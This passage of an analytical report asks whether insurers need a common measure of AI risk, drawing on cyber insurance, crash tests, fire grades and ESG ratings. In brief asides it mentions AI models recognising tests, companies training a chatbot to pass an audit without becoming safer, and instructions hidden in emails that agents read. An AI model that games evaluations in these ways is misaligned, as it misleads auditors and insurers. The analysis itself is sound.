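To require MFA, an insurer only has to believe that it reduces losses, whereas setting a fair discount for it requires knowing by how much. Insurers could therefore agree on minimum controls without agreeing on a measure of risk. Trout and colleagues argue that reinsurers and regulators should have pushed for these standards sooner, and that doing so might have lessened the ransomware surge.

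The insurer still has to find out whether the control is in place. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated on its form that it used MFA, but according to Travelers it used MFA only on its firewall. Travelers learned this only after the attack, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

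### What an outside scan can see

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell scores that don't depend on what the customer reports. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes how such companies map the internet addresses and domains that an organisation uses, look for weaknesses at those addresses, and turn what they find into a score.

For example, a scanner might find that a hospital's email server runs software with a known flaw. If the flaw is still there two months later, the hospital's grade for "patching cadence", or how quickly it installs security updates, goes down. Bitsight also looks for badly configured encryption, unnecessary openings to the internet and signs that criminals already control some of the company's computers.

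An external scan can detect a flaw in a hospital's internet-facing systems, but it usually can't show whether the hospital has working backups or which employees hold administrator passwords. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) describes the choice between scans and questionnaires as one between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it.

Scans also miss many small and medium-sized organisations, according to *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025), which instead looks at the technology visible on their websites.

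Bitsight's data may be cyber insurance's closest thing to a common measure. Insurers that write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use it, according to Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. But each insurer can put the data into its own formula, a SecurityScorecard score isn't the same as a Bitsight score, and both kinds of score have much shorter records than credit ratings.

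### Do the scores predict claims?

Marsh McLennan, which owns the broker Marsh, matched Bitsight scores with its own customers' records for about 12,000 organisations. It looked at their scores at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021, then counted the attacks they reported to their insurers during that year. The average rate was 2.35 incidents per 100 organisations a year.

| Bitsight score | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band |
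|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

An insurer can use figures like these to estimate expected losses. Suppose an incident costs $400,000, and the chance of one each year is 1.5% for a company in the top band and 7.2% for a company in the bottom band. Their expected annual losses are then $6,000 and $28,800. The score still poorly predicts what will happen to any one company, since about 93% of companies in the bottom band would have no incident that year.

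Among the 14 measures that showed a significant correlation, patching cadence was the best predictor and the overall score was only the fifth-best. Bitsight had given too little weight to the strongest signals and planned to correct this, partly because of the study. Finding the mistake required records of what happened afterwards as well as the scores.

Marsh McLennan and SecurityScorecard did a similar study of about 12,000 organisations and found seven factors that predicted incidents. The strongest was endpoint security, which reflects such things as whether computers run up-to-date browsers and operating systems. Size mattered a lot too. The incident rate was 1.6% for companies with revenue below $100 million and 9.9% for those above $1 billion, a bigger gap than the one between Bitsight's best and worst bands. (The rates by size imply an overall rate of about 3.9%, although the study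 reports 3.1%.)

Revenue is free to look up, so a score is worth paying for only if it improves on predictions made from revenue alone. It probably does, but the Bitsight bands don't show by how much, because Marsh McLennan didn't control for company size.

Both scoring companies supplied data for these studies and use the results to sell scores, while Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance and advice. But Marsh McLennan kept its claims data to itself, so Bitsight couldn't try different weightings until one fit the claims. SecurityScorecard (2022) concedes that its results "are correlations, not causal studies."

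### Which controls work

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, on whether security measures are associated with fewer incidents. The best predictor was a company's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker might get in, followed by patching cadence. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

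Microsoft found that MFA reduced the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%. But when Marsh compared insured companies' questionnaires with their claims, MFA had the weakest effect of all the controls it tested. MFA scored 1.44 on Marsh's measure of effectiveness, compared with 5.58 for "hardening", which includes steps such as switching off unneeded features.

Both results may be right. If a company protects 990 accounts with MFA and forgets ten, an attacker can try those ten. Companies that adopt MFA may also differ from the rest in other ways, and Marsh's comparison didn't adjust for that. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has it. If they are right, a yes-or-no questionnaire, or a certificate that works like one, leaves out the more important information.

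Most of the industry studies have an obvious sponsor. Microsoft and Google tested their own login protection. The insurers Coalition and At-Bay used their own claims data, and At-Bay found that customers with Microsoft's on-premises email server filed claims nearly three times as often as those with Google's cloud email. Woods and Seymour are affiliated with Coalition, which scans its customers' systems and so benefits when studies emphasize weaknesses that a scan can find. They point out that studies also emphasize these weaknesses because researchers study what they can easily measure.

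*SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, a review of academic work by Woods and Böhme, shows how simple comparisons can make higher security spending appear to go with more break-ins. For example, a bank spends millions on security because criminals attack it every day, while a florist spends nothing and criminals ignore it. Once researchers account for how often criminals attack a company and how exposed it is, good security goes with fewer break-ins, especially in studies that use several indicators of security.

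A cyber insurer has to estimate both the customer's defences and the attackers' behaviour. *SoK: Cyber Insurance* (Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti) therefore treats assessing a company's risk and predicting an attack as different tasks. Credit ratings had fewer problems of this kind, because nobody is trying to make a borrower default.

### Late pooling and heavy reinsurance

Few insurers had enough claims to test these controls on their own, so they needed to pool their records. From 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security brought insurers and security experts together to plan a shared, anonymous store of incident data, but the plans didn't produce a working one. Several large insurers set up CyberAcuView only in 2021, 24 years after AIG's first policy and after ransomware had already caused heavy losses. It combines its members' data and gives them the analysis, rather than giving auditors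 or customers a public scale.

Insurers pass on cyber risk to protect themselves from gaps in their own and other insurers' knowledge. Trout and colleagues report that insurers hand about half of all cyber premiums to reinsurers, which pay a share of the claims in return. A think-tank memo, FDD (2025), attributes this reliance to accumulation risk, since the same malware can hit companies in both Florida and Ohio. Insurers therefore need more capital for cyber policies than for other kinds, and can sell fewer of them.

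FDD exaggerates slightly when it says company size and industry make no difference. A flaw in one email server harms only the companies that use it, so an insurer can spread its customers across different software. But FDD is probably right about the main problem, and better scores for individual customers would do little to solve it.

### Prices fall while claims rise

After the ransomware surge, insurers' results improved and more of them competed for business. US premiums fell for the first time in 2024, by 7% to $9.14 billion, even though the number of claims rose by almost 40%, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. Worldwide premiums still grew by 7% to nearly $15 billion. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, says most of the growth was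 outside the US.

The US loss ratio reached 53% in 2025, passing 50% for the first time since the surge. Prices still fell in the first quarter of 2026, the eighth straight quarter of cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), which cites the insurance rating agency AM Best. American insurers' premiums rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion in 2025, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of the increase to one insurer moving existing business into the US.

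AM Best's Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, whereas this time insurers were cutting prices faster as losses rose. Insurers now have far better data than in 2019, but evidently they still undercut one another when capital is plentiful.

This suggests that a common measure could help AI insurers charge system B a quarter of what they charge system A, but would not stop competition from moving both prices up and down together. An audit is worth less when prices are low. If a soft market halves every premium, the $46,875 that an audit could save B falls to about $23,400, although neither system has become any safer.

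### Was the market stunted?

Trout and colleagues call the cyber insurance market "well below its potential" and blame siloed data, policies that buyers can't easily compare, and slow agreement on minimum controls. They report that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in the average breach at an insured company, and between 1% and 10% of losses across the whole economy.

Some of their figures are inconsistent. They put total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, but even 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion, about six times the $16 billion in premiums that insurers collect worldwide. If insurers pay out about half of those premiums, and this covers 1% to 10% of losses, total losses are between $80 billion and $800 billion. That would still leave a very large gap between total and insured losses.

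Their complaint about policy wording is also only partly right. Romanosky, one of the report's co-authors, and colleagues were surprised by how similar the policies' coverage was. Six policies were enough to find 88% of the types of covered loss in a sample of 67. The exclusions varied much more, with 58 kinds. A buyer could easily find two policies that both covered business interruption and learn how their exclusions differed only after making a claim.

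On the other hand, US premiums grew roughly ninefold between 2012 and 2024, and the business has remained profitable. In 2019, Romanosky and colleagues cited a forecast that the market would reach $20 billion by 2025, which was optimistic but not wildly wrong. The market does not look like a failure, but it is still small compared with other insurance. In 2021, cyber made up about 0.6% of US property and casualty premiums, again excluding surplus lines.

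The cyber insurance market formed without a settled risk measure. The lack of one probably made prices more erratic, since insurers that had borrowed their figures from pension lawsuits and competitors had little warning of ransomware. It may also have kept some careful companies from buying. But the fear that one attack could hit thousands of customers seems to explain low limits and heavy reinsurance better than the missing measure does. Woods and Böhme found that cyber losses are not exceptional in their typical or extreme size, which makes it less likely that they were too strange to price.

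This means AI insurance could grow to billions of dollars without a common risk measure, but audits would not necessarily grow with it. Cyber insurers found questionnaires and scans cheaper than auditors, and most never needed an auditor's report to quote a price. Where security audits did sell widely, as with SOC 2, the demand came mainly from business customers.

### Did insurers make their customers more secure?

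The Department of Homeland Security, quoted in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), expected insurers to reduce successful cyberattacks by offering more cover to companies that took precautions and basing premiums on how well each one protected itself. Scholars sometimes call insurers in this role private regulators.

There is little sign that cyber insurance improved companies' security in its first twenty years. A discount for having a written security policy encourages companies to write one, but not necessarily to follow it. Insurers were more active after a breach, when many sent in approved lawyers and computer investigators. Their help can reduce the cost of an attack but can't prevent it.

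Insurers had more influence after 2020 because companies that wanted cover often had to adopt MFA first. This probably pushed some companies to act sooner, but it is hard to say how many, since Microsoft, regulators and large customers were also pushing for MFA. The weak result for MFA in Marsh's claims data leaves some doubt about how much the requirement achieved.

The fall in loss ratios after 2021 is poor evidence that customers improved their security. If prices double and claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 73% drops to about 37%. Insurers had also turned away some of the riskiest applicants, which lowered the average risk among their customers without making any company more secure.

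Tracking attacks on similar companies with and without insurance would provide stronger evidence, but even that could mislead because attackers respond to defences. If a criminal gives up on an insured dentist with MFA and attacks the uninsured dentist next door, the insurer avoids a claim, but the total number of attacks stays the same.

Competition makes the role harder for insurers to maintain. An insurer that requires a $20,000 security improvement can lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. Trout and colleagues warn that this happens when prices are falling, as they have been for about two years. The insurer may also pay to make a customer safer, then lose the benefit when the customer leaves at the next renewal.

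### What is different about AI

The most important difference is that little AI can be scanned from the outside. As Tokio Marine's Tomo Asaka points out, most of it runs inside companies. Nobody outside a law firm, for example, can check the AI agent that summarises its documents.

An outsider can reach a customer-service chatbot more easily, by talking to it. But telling system A from system B takes about 100,000 conversations, whereas a scanner can spot an old email server with a few messages. A company might reasonably object to a stranger starting that many conversations, and it could block them. A scan might identify the chatbot's model, but companies that use the same model can have very different losses.

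There are also fewer public records of AI failures than of data breaches. Breach notification laws require American companies to notify people whose data they lose, and many academic studies of cyber risk rely on the resulting records. No similarly broad law requires a company to disclose that its chatbot gave customers the wrong price. Researchers who wanted to repeat Marsh McLennan's study for AI would have to get both test results and loss data from private companies.

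AI risk may be easier to price than cyber risk in other respects. Many AI losses involve no attacker, so a tested error rate might predict them better than a security score predicts break-ins. Agents that read emails from strangers are an exception, since criminals can hide instructions in the text. Trout and colleagues add that insurers should find AI failure data easier to share. The rate at which a company's chatbot invents facts reveals nobody's personal details and wouldn't help a hacker, whereas a list of the company's unpatched computers would.

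AI insurers could also repeat the mistake cyber insurers made before ransomware. Insurers that measured risk by the number of customer records were unprepared when attackers began shutting down factories. If an AI insurer measures risk by the number of false promises a chatbot makes, it may be just as unprepared for an agent that deletes a customer's database, and AI systems are changing faster than ransomware did.

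Scanning won't work for most AI systems, so insurers that want more than a questionnaire will need someone with inside access. This gives AI auditors an opportunity that security auditors mostly didn't have. Model suppliers may still compete with auditors, since suppliers can see a good deal of how customers use their models. If a supplier sold that information to insurers, with the customer's permission, the information could serve the same purpose as a security scan, and insurers might bypass auditors again.

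## How an imperfect common measure helps or harms safety

Any common measure of AI risk will be wrong in places, as credit ratings and security scores have been. It could still make AI safer if the companies that earn better scores also cause fewer losses. Insurers have tried imperfect measures for cars, fire departments and electrical goods.

### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has crash-tested new cars since 1995 and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The tests are crude. In one, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with a dummy the size of an average man at the wheel, though drivers vary in size and hit many kinds of objects.

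IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates in good-rated and lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. The estimate is right only if good-rated cars really are safer and the tests are the reason carmakers built more of them.

Cars with good side-impact ratings seem to be safer. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) examined side crashes in cars with side airbags, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated acceptable were 64% less likely to die, so most of the benefit came from moving from poor to acceptable.

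The gap is smaller for the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include all frontal crashes, and the effect in small overlap crashes alone is probably larger.

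The tests' effect on what carmakers did is harder to measure. IIHS credits the tests with the whole rise in good ratings, but carmakers also faced federal rules, lawsuits and customers who wanted safer cars. If a third of the rise would have happened anyway, the estimate falls to about 32,000 lives saved. IIHS also compares $538 billion in benefits with the $600 million it received from insurers, a nearly 900-fold return, but this leaves out whatever carmakers spent on making cars stronger.

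The best evidence that the tests influenced carmakers comes from a flaw in the small overlap test, which covered only the driver's side when IIHS introduced it in 2012. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 models, and some strengthened the driver's side more than the passenger's. A carmaker improving its cars for other reasons would have had little cause to favor the side that IIHS tested.

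### Fire grades and electrical standards

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also wrote the standard AI exclusions, grades the fire protection of American communities from class 1, the best, to class 10, which means no recognised protection. Its inspectors award points for features such as fire engines, training, water pressure and the number of phone lines into the dispatch centre. According to ISO's *How prepared is your local fire department?*, communities with the worst grades have at least twice the fire losses per $1,000 of insured property as those with the best. Verisk, which owns ISO and sells the grades, reports in *The nuances of fire station type in predicting future losses* that the grade predicts losses 3.58 times as well as the type of fire station does.

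In *Fire Protection Classifications for Homeowners Insurance*, the actuaries VonSeggern, Feldmeier and colleagues tested fire protection classes on home insurance data from Michigan in the 1990s. The classes separated well-protected communities from those with little or no protection. But among classes 3 to 6, which included most of the state's metropolitan areas, the worse classes did not have higher losses. A town in that range could pay for new fire engines, move up a class and have the same losses as before.

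One proposal was to add each town's own fire record to its engineering grade. The record would count in full for a town with 683 fire claims and at half weight for a town with 171. An AI insurer could do roughly the same with audit results, relying on them at first and giving more weight to claims as they come in.

None of this shows that grading made towns safer. A rich suburb may have newer houses as well as a better fire department, so its losses would be low even if nobody graded it. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers give discounts because such schedules work, and cite a finding that adopting up-to-date building codes returns $11 for every $1 spent. That is good evidence for building codes, but it doesn't show the effect of grading towns.

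Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was a new fire hazard. UL writes safety standards and certifies products that meet them, so its mark shows that a product passed but gives no estimate of losses. Retailers and insurers came to expect the mark even where no law required it.

Trout and colleagues give the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, as an example of lives saved. UL published a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code began to require it in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

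This looks less impressive in the yearly figures from the National Fire Protection Association, which appear in tables attached to a statement by the home inspectors' society, ASHI (2024).

| Year | Home fires involving electrical failure |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 75,000 |
| 1996 | 63,400 |
| 1998 | 57,900 |
| 1999 | 46,000 |
| 2002 | 54,300 |
| 2016 | 45,300 |

The number had already fallen to 46,000 in 1999, the year of the new requirement. A rule that mostly affects new wiring could hardly have prevented 12,000 fires in its first year. The fire service also changed its reporting system in 1999, and the association warns that its estimates for the next few years are highly uncertain.

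A fairer comparison starts in 2002. Electrical fires fell by about 17% between then and 2016, while the total number of home fires was roughly flat, according to Ahrens (2019), in *Home Structure Fires*. This is some evidence that electrical safety in particular improved, and the devices may have contributed. Over the longer period since 1980, though, electrical fires fell by about 40% and all home fires by about half. (Homes also have far more electrical equipment than they did in 1980, so even a smaller fall could be an achievement.)

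The crash tests are therefore the strongest of these cases. The fire grades and the UL mark probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Improving the score and not the safety

A company that is paid for a better score will look for the cheapest way to get one. In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good passenger-side rating, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

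The SUV rated poor was a Toyota RAV4. The crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than the same test did on the driver's side, and the door came open. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) found that such intrusion was the main reason for the lower ratings. Two of the SUVs had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger's side less well, so an inspector who only looked at them would have missed the problem.

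Passengers got less of the improvement than a buyer would have expected from a good rating, but these results don't show that they were worse off than before the test existed. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to begin with the driver's side, because every car has a driver.

A narrow test of an AI system could help or harm safety. Suppose 120 of system A's 200 errors a year are about refunds and 80 are about delivery dates, and the audit tests only refunds. The company cuts refund errors to 30. The score improves by 75%, while total errors fall by 45%, to 110. An insurer that relied on the score would charge too little, but customers would still be better off. Now suppose the company cut refund errors by training the chatbot to sound certain, and delivery errors rose to 200. The score would be the same, but total errors would have risen to 230.

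The best reply is that the tester can change the test. IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every car it tested earned a good rating on both the driver and passenger sides. A second tester can also help. In an older test that covers more of the car's front, IIHS found little difference between the two sides of the cars it checked, and noted that many models also face similar tests in countries that drive on the left.

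IIHS took five years to add the passenger's side to its crash test. An AI auditor would have to update its tests much faster, and some models can also recognise a test. Auditors could keep some of their questions secret, change them often and check a random sample of real conversations.

Even a score produced honestly can be too coarse. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that detailed crash-test measurements still predicted drivers' deaths when most cars were already within the good range. Ten centimetres less intrusion at the pillar beside the driver was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. Once nearly every car is rated good, a carmaker gains nothing from improving further unless the tester raises the standard or publishes the measurements.

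### Shared errors

Several independent estimates are usually better than one, because some will be too high and others too low. This works less well if the estimators make the same mistakes.

Suppose $n$ auditors each estimate a company's expected loss. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two auditors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

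$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Adding auditors shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the result for five auditors whose individual estimates are typically off by $40,000.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent auditors |
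|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | $17,900 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.36σ² | $24,000 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | $31,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | $38,400 | 1.1 |

If the auditors copy one another until their errors have a correlation of 0.9, five of them are barely more accurate than one. Even a thousand would leave a typical error of about $37,900, compared with about $31,000 for two auditors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Early cyber insurers who copied their competitors' prices had much the same problem.

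A common measure might still be worth having, because the people who build it can pool everyone's data. In the example, it would beat the average of five auditors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 if its own typical error were below $24,000, which is 40% lower than the typical error of each auditor's private method.

But besides accuracy for a single company, it matters to insurers whether they all make the same mistake. Suppose ten insurers each expect $80 million in claims, and a new kind of AI agent doubles the true figure. If they use different methods, some will probably have charged enough. If they all use the same method and it misses the new risk, as happened with the mortgage ratings, all ten will be short of money in the same year and their customers will have no other insurer to turn to.

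Banks had a similar problem with value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on a bad trading day. If a bank's 99% estimate is $50 million, it should lose more than that on only two or three trading days a year. Large banks used similar methods and the same market prices, many of them from calm years. In 2007 and 2008, several banks' losses exceeded their estimates far more often than they should have. Regulators had let banks use these models to calculate how much capital they needed, so several had too little at the same time.

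Property insurers depend on a few modelling firms to estimate hurricane losses. In 2011 one of them, RMS, sharply raised its estimates for parts of the United States, and many of its customers had to reconsider their exposure at the same time. This correction was easier to absorb than the mortgage downgrades because it came from a new model rather than a hurricane.

Gallagher Re suspects that a common test can also make AI systems more alike. A November 2025 outage at one large technology provider, with estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, gives an idea of what a shared failure could cost (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

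Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock warns that without better evaluation, the market risks "defaulting to scale and brand as proxies for safety". That could send even more customers to the same few providers. A good measure could help a small, reliable supplier win some of those customers.

### Too little agreement

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings have the opposite problem, which is that agencies often disagree about the same company. Investors use these ratings to judge things like pollution, treatment of workers and board independence. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

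Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced where the disagreement came from. The table adds an example of how AI auditors might disagree in the same way.

| Reason for disagreement | Share in ESG ratings | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the same thing differently | 56% | One auditor judges privacy by staging attacks, another by counting past complaints |
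| Covering different things | 38% | One auditor includes copyright claims and another leaves them out |
| Giving things different weights | 6% | Both cover privacy and accuracy, but one counts privacy twice as much |

Agreement on weights would therefore achieve little, at least for ESG ratings, unless the agencies also agreed on what to measure and how. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency which scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI auditor who is impressed by a company's security team might likewise score its chatbot too generously.

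Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, so companies can't shop for a lenient agency as banks did when they had mortgage debt rated. Even so, agencies often give the same company different ratings. Changing who pays for AI audits might make auditors more honest, but their results still wouldn't be comparable.

The disagreement weakens companies' incentive to improve. If only one insurer measures data leaks, a company that spends $30,000 to halve them may recover little of that money, for the same reason that system B gains little from one insurer's private method.

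One advantage of disagreement is that people can combine the ratings. If each ESG agency's errors were independent of the others', a correlation of 0.54 would mean that 54% of the variation in a rating reflected something real. Averaging six ratings would raise that to about 88%. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach. It used several agencies' ratings to filter out the noise in one, which more than doubled that rating's estimated relationship with stock returns.

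High agreement among raters is reassuring only if they reached it independently. Two agencies can agree completely and both be wrong, as when both give AAA to the same bad mortgage tranche.

### Lock-in

A measure becomes harder to correct once laws and contracts refer to it. Suppose hundreds of banks require their AI suppliers to hold a grade of B or better, and the grader discovers that its test underestimates the risk from AI agents. A corrected test would drop 300 suppliers below B and put them in breach of contract. The suppliers would object, and so might the banks, which would have to replace them, so the grader would be tempted to leave the test uncorrected.

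UL's standards show how a voluntary measure can become a requirement. According to Trout and colleagues, the electrical codes of the United States, Canada and Mexico came to require that approved organisations such as UL certify some products. The requirement extended the protection of certification to buildings whose owners would have chosen cheaper equipment. But if a safer product doesn't fit the existing standard, its maker may have to wait for a new standard.

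The fire grades show how slow correction can be. ISO revised its schedule in 2013, after using it for more than 30 years and well over a decade after VonSeggern and colleagues found that the middle classes didn't track losses in Michigan. ISO's comparison of the best and worst classes doesn't show whether the middle ones now track losses.

AI standards may need to change much faster. Trout and colleagues expect a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 (from the international standards body, not the Insurance Services Office) about every five years. At the rate they report, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone would double fifteen times in that period. AIUC revises its own standard every quarter, and task length would grow by about 70% in that time. AIUC employs Trout and benefits from the comparison, but a five-year cycle does look too slow for agents.

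Frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a measure works, because each version needs its own record of losses. In three months, ten systems like A would produce about 10 claims, and ten like B would produce two or three. That might just be enough to judge the version. If only 1 error in 500 led to a claim, the first group would produce about one claim and the second probably none, so insurers would learn almost nothing before the next revision. One solution is to keep the definition of a loss fixed while the tests change, so that insurers can at least add up claims across versions.

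Berg and colleagues oppose standardised ESG ratings because of this problem, saying they would "set in stone an imperfect measure" and discourage research into better ones. They would rather standardise what companies disclose and require rating agencies to explain their methods and use the same categories. Agencies would then work from the same facts and compete to interpret them. For AI, this might mean that every company counted and reported its errors in the same way, while insurers judged for themselves what the errors would cost.

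That would lose some of the benefit of a common scale, because customers would again have to choose between conflicting grades. But it would be easier to reverse than a single grade written into every contract.

A common grade can be kept up to date, as IIHS has shown. It toughened its side test in 2021, began rating back-seat protection in another test in 2022 and stopped testing roofs that year because federal standards had become similar. It could make these changes partly because insurers fund it, so it doesn't depend on fees from the carmakers whose ratings it lowers.

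### Harms that insurance prices omit

An insurer cares about the claims it will have to pay. A measure based on those claims could be perfectly accurate and still leave out most of the harm an AI system might do.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and a $50 million liability policy. Its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The insurer's expected loss is only $5,000, because it never pays more than $50 million. The developer's is $100,000, because it can lose at most its $1 billion.

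Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 million a year in expected harm but save the developer and its insurer only about $52,500 between them. The developer would be better off without the safeguard, however well the insurer measured the risk. The developer might even move staff from preventing disasters to reducing small errors, since the small errors affect its premium.

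Some AI disasters could cause losses too large for any one insurer to pay, and probably too large for all insurers together. Many experts warn that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion.

Insurers can also make a disaster worse by withdrawing afterwards. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and damaged property. They blame much of the rest on fear. But insurers also began to exclude terrorism, and airlines and builders whose loans required such cover had to stop work. If AI insurers all relied on one measure and a disaster discredited it, they might withdraw together.

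Insurance prices can also miss smaller harms if the victims don't file claims. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people, who lose an average of $500 each, or $5 million in total. If 20 of them sue and receive $50,000 each, the claims come to $1 million, and an insurer would price the tool as if it did a fifth of the harm it does. Better claims data wouldn't solve this, because many applicants would never learn that the tool had made a mistake.

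The main reply is that insurance can be one layer among several. American nuclear power has worked this way for decades under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible beyond that. Each company has some reason to care about the others' safety because it would help pay for their accidents. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI, in which the government could demand security and openness in return for its guarantee.

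An overly generous guarantee can weaken incentives. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme set up after 2001 as a straight subsidy, and say there is some evidence that it led to moral hazard. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a little money.

Another proposal, which Trout and colleagues attribute to Weil, is to make companies pay more for near misses. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, and a court could add it to the damages. Insurance premiums would then start to reflect the risk of such a disaster before one happened. But the court would have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 chance, and nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well. Scholars also disagree about whether larger punitive damages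 would do more good than harm, partly because they make liability harder to insure.

An insurance grade would not be a good guide to catastrophic risk. A developer could have the fewest paid claims in the industry and also the model most likely to help someone build a weapon. Regulators would have to test for catastrophic risk separately, and customers would have to know that the grade doesn't cover it.

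### When a flawed measure beats none

Insurers without a measure of AI risk still have to set prices, and they base them on revenue, headcount and reputation. A flawed measure can be wrong quite often and still be useful if it is better than those.

Suppose an audit grades systems like A and B correctly four times out of five, and half the applicants are of each kind. Among systems with the better grade, 80% are like B and 20% are like A, so the average expected loss is $32,000. With the same allowances for accumulation, margin and expenses as before, the premium is $50,000 for systems with the better grade and $106,250 for those with the worse grade.

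If A's company reduces its error rate to B's, its chance of the better grade rises from 20% to 80%. It can expect to save 60% of the difference between the two premiums, or $33,750 a year. A perfect audit would save it $93,750, and with no measure it would save almost nothing. An audit that is wrong one time in five therefore provides more than a third of the incentive that a perfect one would.

Now suppose a real improvement costs $30,000 a year, but for $10,000 the company can train A to do well on the audit without making fewer mistakes elsewhere. Training for the audit is the better deal. If every company with a system like A does this, the two kinds of system get the same grades, so the grades become meaningless and the premium goes back to $78,125 for everyone. The companies have then paid for audits and test preparation and are no safer, so they would have been better off with no measure.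 If training for the audit cost $40,000 instead, the companies would make the real improvement.

The crash tests were hard to cheat because a car couldn't easily do well without being stronger somewhere, even if only on one side. A written AI safety policy is much cheaper to produce than a safer chatbot, so a measure that gives points for documents is more likely to do harm. Measures based on errors in real use should be harder to cheat, as long as someone outside the company checks the error count.

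People also need to be able to discover a flawed measure's errors before too much depends on it. Yearly insurance claims could expose an inaccurate grade for ordinary chatbot errors, but an inaccurate grade for rare disasters could go unnoticed until one happens. Insurers can limit the damage by holding some capital in case the measure is wrong, and regulators can avoid requiring a particular grade until someone has compared it with actual losses.

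These conditions are easiest to meet for common, fairly small losses, such as those from false promises by customer-service chatbots. If a grade for those losses were wrong by half, an insurer with enough reserves could absorb the loss and correct its prices at the next renewal. If governments used a grade to decide which frontier models were safe to release, the same mistake could be impossible to undo.

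## Proposals for a common measure of AI risk

Researchers, insurers and legislators have proposed several ways to supply some of the evidence insurers need to use an audit to set a premium. Two American states have passed laws on one of them, licensed verifiers.

| Proposal | Who supplies data | Who calculates | Who pays | Who relies on it | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and claims database | Companies and insurers | Each insurer | Government or member insurers | Insurers and researchers | New incidents contradict old estimates |
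| Points schedule | Companies and their auditors | A ratings bureau | Probably insurers, by subscription | Insurers | The bureau compares scores with claims |
| Independent rating body | Auditors and insurers | The body itself | Insurers or a pooled fund | Insurers and customers | The body compares forecasts with claims |
| Licensed verifiers | The company under assessment | The verifier | Usually the same company | Customers, courts and insurers | The state reviews the licence |
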